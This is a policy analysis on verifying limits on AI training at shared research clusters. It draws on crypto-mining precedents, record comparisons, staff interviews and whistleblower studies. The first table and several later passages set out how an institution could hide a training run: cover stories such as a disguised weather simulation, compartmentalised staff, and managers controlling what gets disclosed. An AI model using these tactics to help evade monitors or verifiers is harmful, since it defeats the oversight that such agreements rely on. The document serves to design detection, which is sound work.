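| Scheduler administrators | One project holding thousands of chips for weeks, or busy nodes with no listed job | Call it a priority project; excluding them is difficult, because they run the machine | Yes, in a broad sense: a site administrator noticed the overloaded node at the data centre that CERN helped |
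| Allocation committee | A project much larger than any it has approved | Grant the time directly, so that the committee never sees the request | No; the American miner used time granted to approved projects, and no committee is known to have noticed |
| Network security staff | Many terabytes of text arriving and a large file leaving, with little in between | Describe both as scientific data | Yes, in Rio de Janeiro and, through an automatic alert, in the ROME case |
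| Storage and power staff | Huge checkpoints at regular intervals, and a rhythm in the power draw | Give them a cover story; the building can't run without them | No |
| Fellow users | Longer queues and fewer free nodes | Blame maintenance or a priority project | Yes, on a single laboratory computer at Riverside; possibly at CSIRO |
| Supplier engineers | Faults on chips that should be idle or doing lighter work | Escort them, or have employees do the repairs | Not for mining, but Edinburgh's supplier warned it about the 2020 break-in |
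| Peer centres | Very little, unless the centres share users or suppliers | Tell them nothing | Yes, but only after the American centre's alert |

An institution can usually hide training more easily by giving its staff a cover story than by keeping them away from the machine. Long jobs on many nodes are normal on a research cluster, and staff at a government laboratory may be used to projects they can't ask about. The American miner's research excuse failed because staff examined his program, but management that was hiding its own training could forbid staff to do that.

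An institution that disguises a training run as a weather simulation needs a story that satisfies everyone who sees part of the work. A weather simulation writes out maps of wind and temperature, while a large training run saves enormous checkpoints, so storage staff might notice the difference in the size and timing of the files. Members of the allocation committee would know that they had never given a weather project half the cluster, and the institute's own weather researchers might wonder who was running it. But each of these people could think of an innocent explanation, and they might never discuss what they had seen with each other.

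Excluding people can also attract attention. If management closed off half the cluster, its users would notice the longer queues, and a supplier's engineer would notice that a room was suddenly off limits. They would know the institute was hiding something, but not that it was training a model.

During the University of Bath's response to the 2020 break-in, the IT department's deputy director approved an engineer's draft message but left out its reference to SSH keys, according to Davenport. Managers may have ordinary reasons for such a change, but it shows that they can control what an official message reveals. They had less control over the technical staff's contacts at other universities, who supplied much of Bath's information. Those contacts were sharing a warning about intruders, though, which was in everyone's interest. Staff would probably be more careful about discussing their own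 institution's secret project.

Supplier engineers and peer centres are useful because they don't work for the institution, so its managers can't order them to stay silent. But they see much less than its own staff do. In the American case, the other centres searched their own machines and had no way to search anyone else's. A supplier may also be reluctant to accuse a large customer.

### What outsiders learned from Sarov

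The Russian nuclear centre discovered its miners, but outsiders learned of this only when the centre chose to announce it, about five months after the mining had stopped. The dates of the mining became public only in 2019, through court materials.

Until then, outsiders had little more than the centre's assurance that it had acted in time. A defence lawyer, Alexei Kovalyov, disputed the impression this gave, telling Russian television that the men "were not detained on the first day they began to mine", according to The Moscow Times.

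According to The Moscow Times, the centre also said in 2018 that such cases had become frequent at Russian companies with a lot of computing power. If that was true, other institutions had found miners too, and outsiders have no way to count those cases.

The court materials exist because Russia prosecuted the men, who had acted against the centre's wishes. If the centre's managers had ordered the computing themselves, there would probably have been no trial and no public record. An independent inspector general made the mining at the American centres public. A verifier likewise needs a source of information that the institution's managers can't shut off.

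### Comparing the institution's records

One such source is a comparison of records from different people and instruments. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of large undeclared use of AI chips: the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed readings don't fit the declared program.

Invented figures can illustrate the supposed weather simulation. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available over 60 days. The allocation record assigns half of them, 7.2 million, to the weather project. The accounting log shows that the project used all of its share, and the electricity meter shows that the chips were busy. All three records agree because the operator planned the hidden training run to fit them.

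The verifier then re-runs a small part of the simulation and works out that the whole project should have taken only 300,000 chip-hours:

unexplained chip-hours = 7.2 million − 0.3 million = 6.9 million

That is enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The operator could avoid this gap by declaring a simulation that really needs 7.2 million chip-hours, but it would then have to produce convincing results for a simulation it never ran.

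A smaller gap would be much harder to interpret, since honest scientists often write slow programs. Scher and Thiergart explain that honest AI training can also look suspicious, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, so an honest operator would seem to be hiding 5 × 10²⁴, and a dishonest one could use the same excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier should assume the efficiency that a good operator can achieve in practice, and help honest operators reach it.

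These checks are particularly awkward on a research cluster because so much of its work isn't AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move such work to ordinary processors, or the verifier could inspect the code, develop a special test for that type of program, or check the work openly if it isn't sensitive. Scher and Thiergart prefer to house AI chips in separate buildings, where other power-intensive work can't distort the electricity readings. That would be expensive for a university whose simulations and AI projects share the same nodes.

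Open inspection might be acceptable for a weather model, but a centre like Sarov would rule it out for much of its work. The centre could then describe a training run as a weapons simulation and refuse to show anyone the code. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites because inspectors might otherwise see military secrets.

Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether the declared work makes sense for the institution. Their example is a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The same claim from a national weather service would be much less surprising, so this check is weakest at institutions that already do a lot of large-scale science.

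Cryptocurrency mining is one of the easiest uses to confirm, because a verifier can check a miner's results the way a mining pool does. There is no equally simple check for a weather simulation or a training run.

### Asking the staff

Records can be false, so verification researchers also want to question the people who work with the machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether an organisation is doing forbidden AI research, several of which would also help uncover a forbidden training run. The table gives the precedents Scher cites and the main weakness of each proposal.

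| Proposal | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | The US financial regulator, the SEC, has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 | Somebody has to know enough and be willing to talk |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a facility's personnel | Staff can lie |
| Short-notice inspections | The same convention allows them at any facility, with no right of refusal | No country has ever used this right |
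| Resident inspectors | The US nuclear regulator has kept them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 | They may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement |
| Records on request | The chemical weapons treaty gives inspectors access to facility records | The operator writes the records |
| Statements signed by several employees | American chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts | A determined violator can find people to sign |

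Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. For organisations that have declared themselves, he prefers automated checks of their code and AI use. An institution that openly runs a shared cluster but hides one of its jobs falls between these cases, so a verifier would probably want to use both approaches.

The personnel measures would also be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes in less than a year, whereas many of the technical methods need several years of research.

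An employee may be afraid to be seen talking to a verifier. Ordinary encrypted messages may not help, since the institution could be watching the employee on camera or have access to their computer. Baker and colleagues propose that all staff in relevant jobs regularly visit a building that the verifier secures, for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out.

During the visit, employees could read the parts of the operator's declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen. In the weather example, a storage administrator might read that the project had written hourly maps, and remember that it had written a few enormous files instead. The administrator could tell the verifier that the declaration was wrong without even suspecting a training run.

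The operator might leave some of these people off the list of relevant staff, or send impostors. The verifier could compare the list with publications and social media profiles, and test whether visitors know what someone in their job should know. Rewards might also lead an employee to invent a violation for the money. Baker and colleagues would limit payments to allegations that the verifier can confirm independently.

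Stricter proposals would give inspectors physical access to the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would initially make that access continuous. It would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. A university might find this intrusive, but the verifier would depend much less on what the staff choose to report.

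### Secrecy, compartments and loyalty

An institution could try to defeat all the personnel measures by telling very few people. It could choose loyal employees, watch them closely and divide the work so that most know only their own part. Nuclear weapons laboratories have long practised such secrecy, and Sarov's residents still face travel restrictions. Baker and colleagues accept that a major effort like this might succeed, and they say it is unclear how reliable whistleblower programmes and interviews are.

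Nobody knows how few people a secret training run would need. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers about AI models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. But those people developed and tested major products, and a group that copied published methods might manage with far fewer. AI systems can also do more and more of the engineering, which reduces the number of people who could reveal the run.

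Baker and colleagues reply that deceiving a verifier brings more people into the secret, because someone has to alter the logs, defeat the sensors or tamper with the chips. Few people have the skills to do this well. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. They add that people will probably still build and maintain the data centre even if AI replaces the engineers. The institution's AI systems could also be required to refuse such work and report it. Someone could remove that behaviour, but that person would be another possible witness.

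These replies are fairly convincing for a large run on a shared cluster, where many outside users would see its effects, but less so for a small, separate site with no other users. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. Small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 500 chips would draw about half a megawatt, about as much as many ordinary buildings.

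An institution that wanted to hide a training run might therefore avoid its shared cluster, but it would still have to obtain chips without anyone tracing them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced the ownership of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Most of the rest probably have ordinary owners, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner.

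Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known clusters. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can insist that the operator switch them off. This would work, but it would also stop every legitimate project on the cluster, so a verifier would need strong grounds to demand it.

### Would anyone report their own institution?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, sometimes alongside others. About a fifth of the cases came from intelligence, the most common field in the sample, so strict secrecy doesn't always prevent whistleblowing.

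The whistleblowers' organisations or colleagues retaliated in 57–67% of cases, and four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Half of them first reported the problem internally. Doing so would be a serious mistake if the managers who received the report had ordered the training run themselves.

The legal protection may also be weak. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government-led project to build highly capable AI. It points out that nobody has tested whether existing law would protect staff who used the project's internal channels for dissent. Staff may have to show a "substantial and specific danger", which is difficult when experts disagree about the risks of AI. An agreement with a clear limit on training would help, because an employee would only have to report that the institution had broken the limit.

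Even a willing whistleblower might report too late to stop the training. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but that could still be far too slow for a two-month training run. A late report would still help, because the verifier could demand that the institution hand over or delete the finished model.

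Beri and Baker's sample has the same weakness as the list of mining cases. It includes only people who spoke up successfully and became well known, so it can't show how many others knew of wrongdoing and stayed silent.

The mining cases are even less informative about whistleblowing. The staff who reported miners were doing what their employer wanted, so they had little reason to fear retaliation. The three men at Sarov may have kept their secret for five months, but they were hiding it from their employer rather than on its behalf. No employee in the known cases told an outsider about computing that the institution's managers had ordered.
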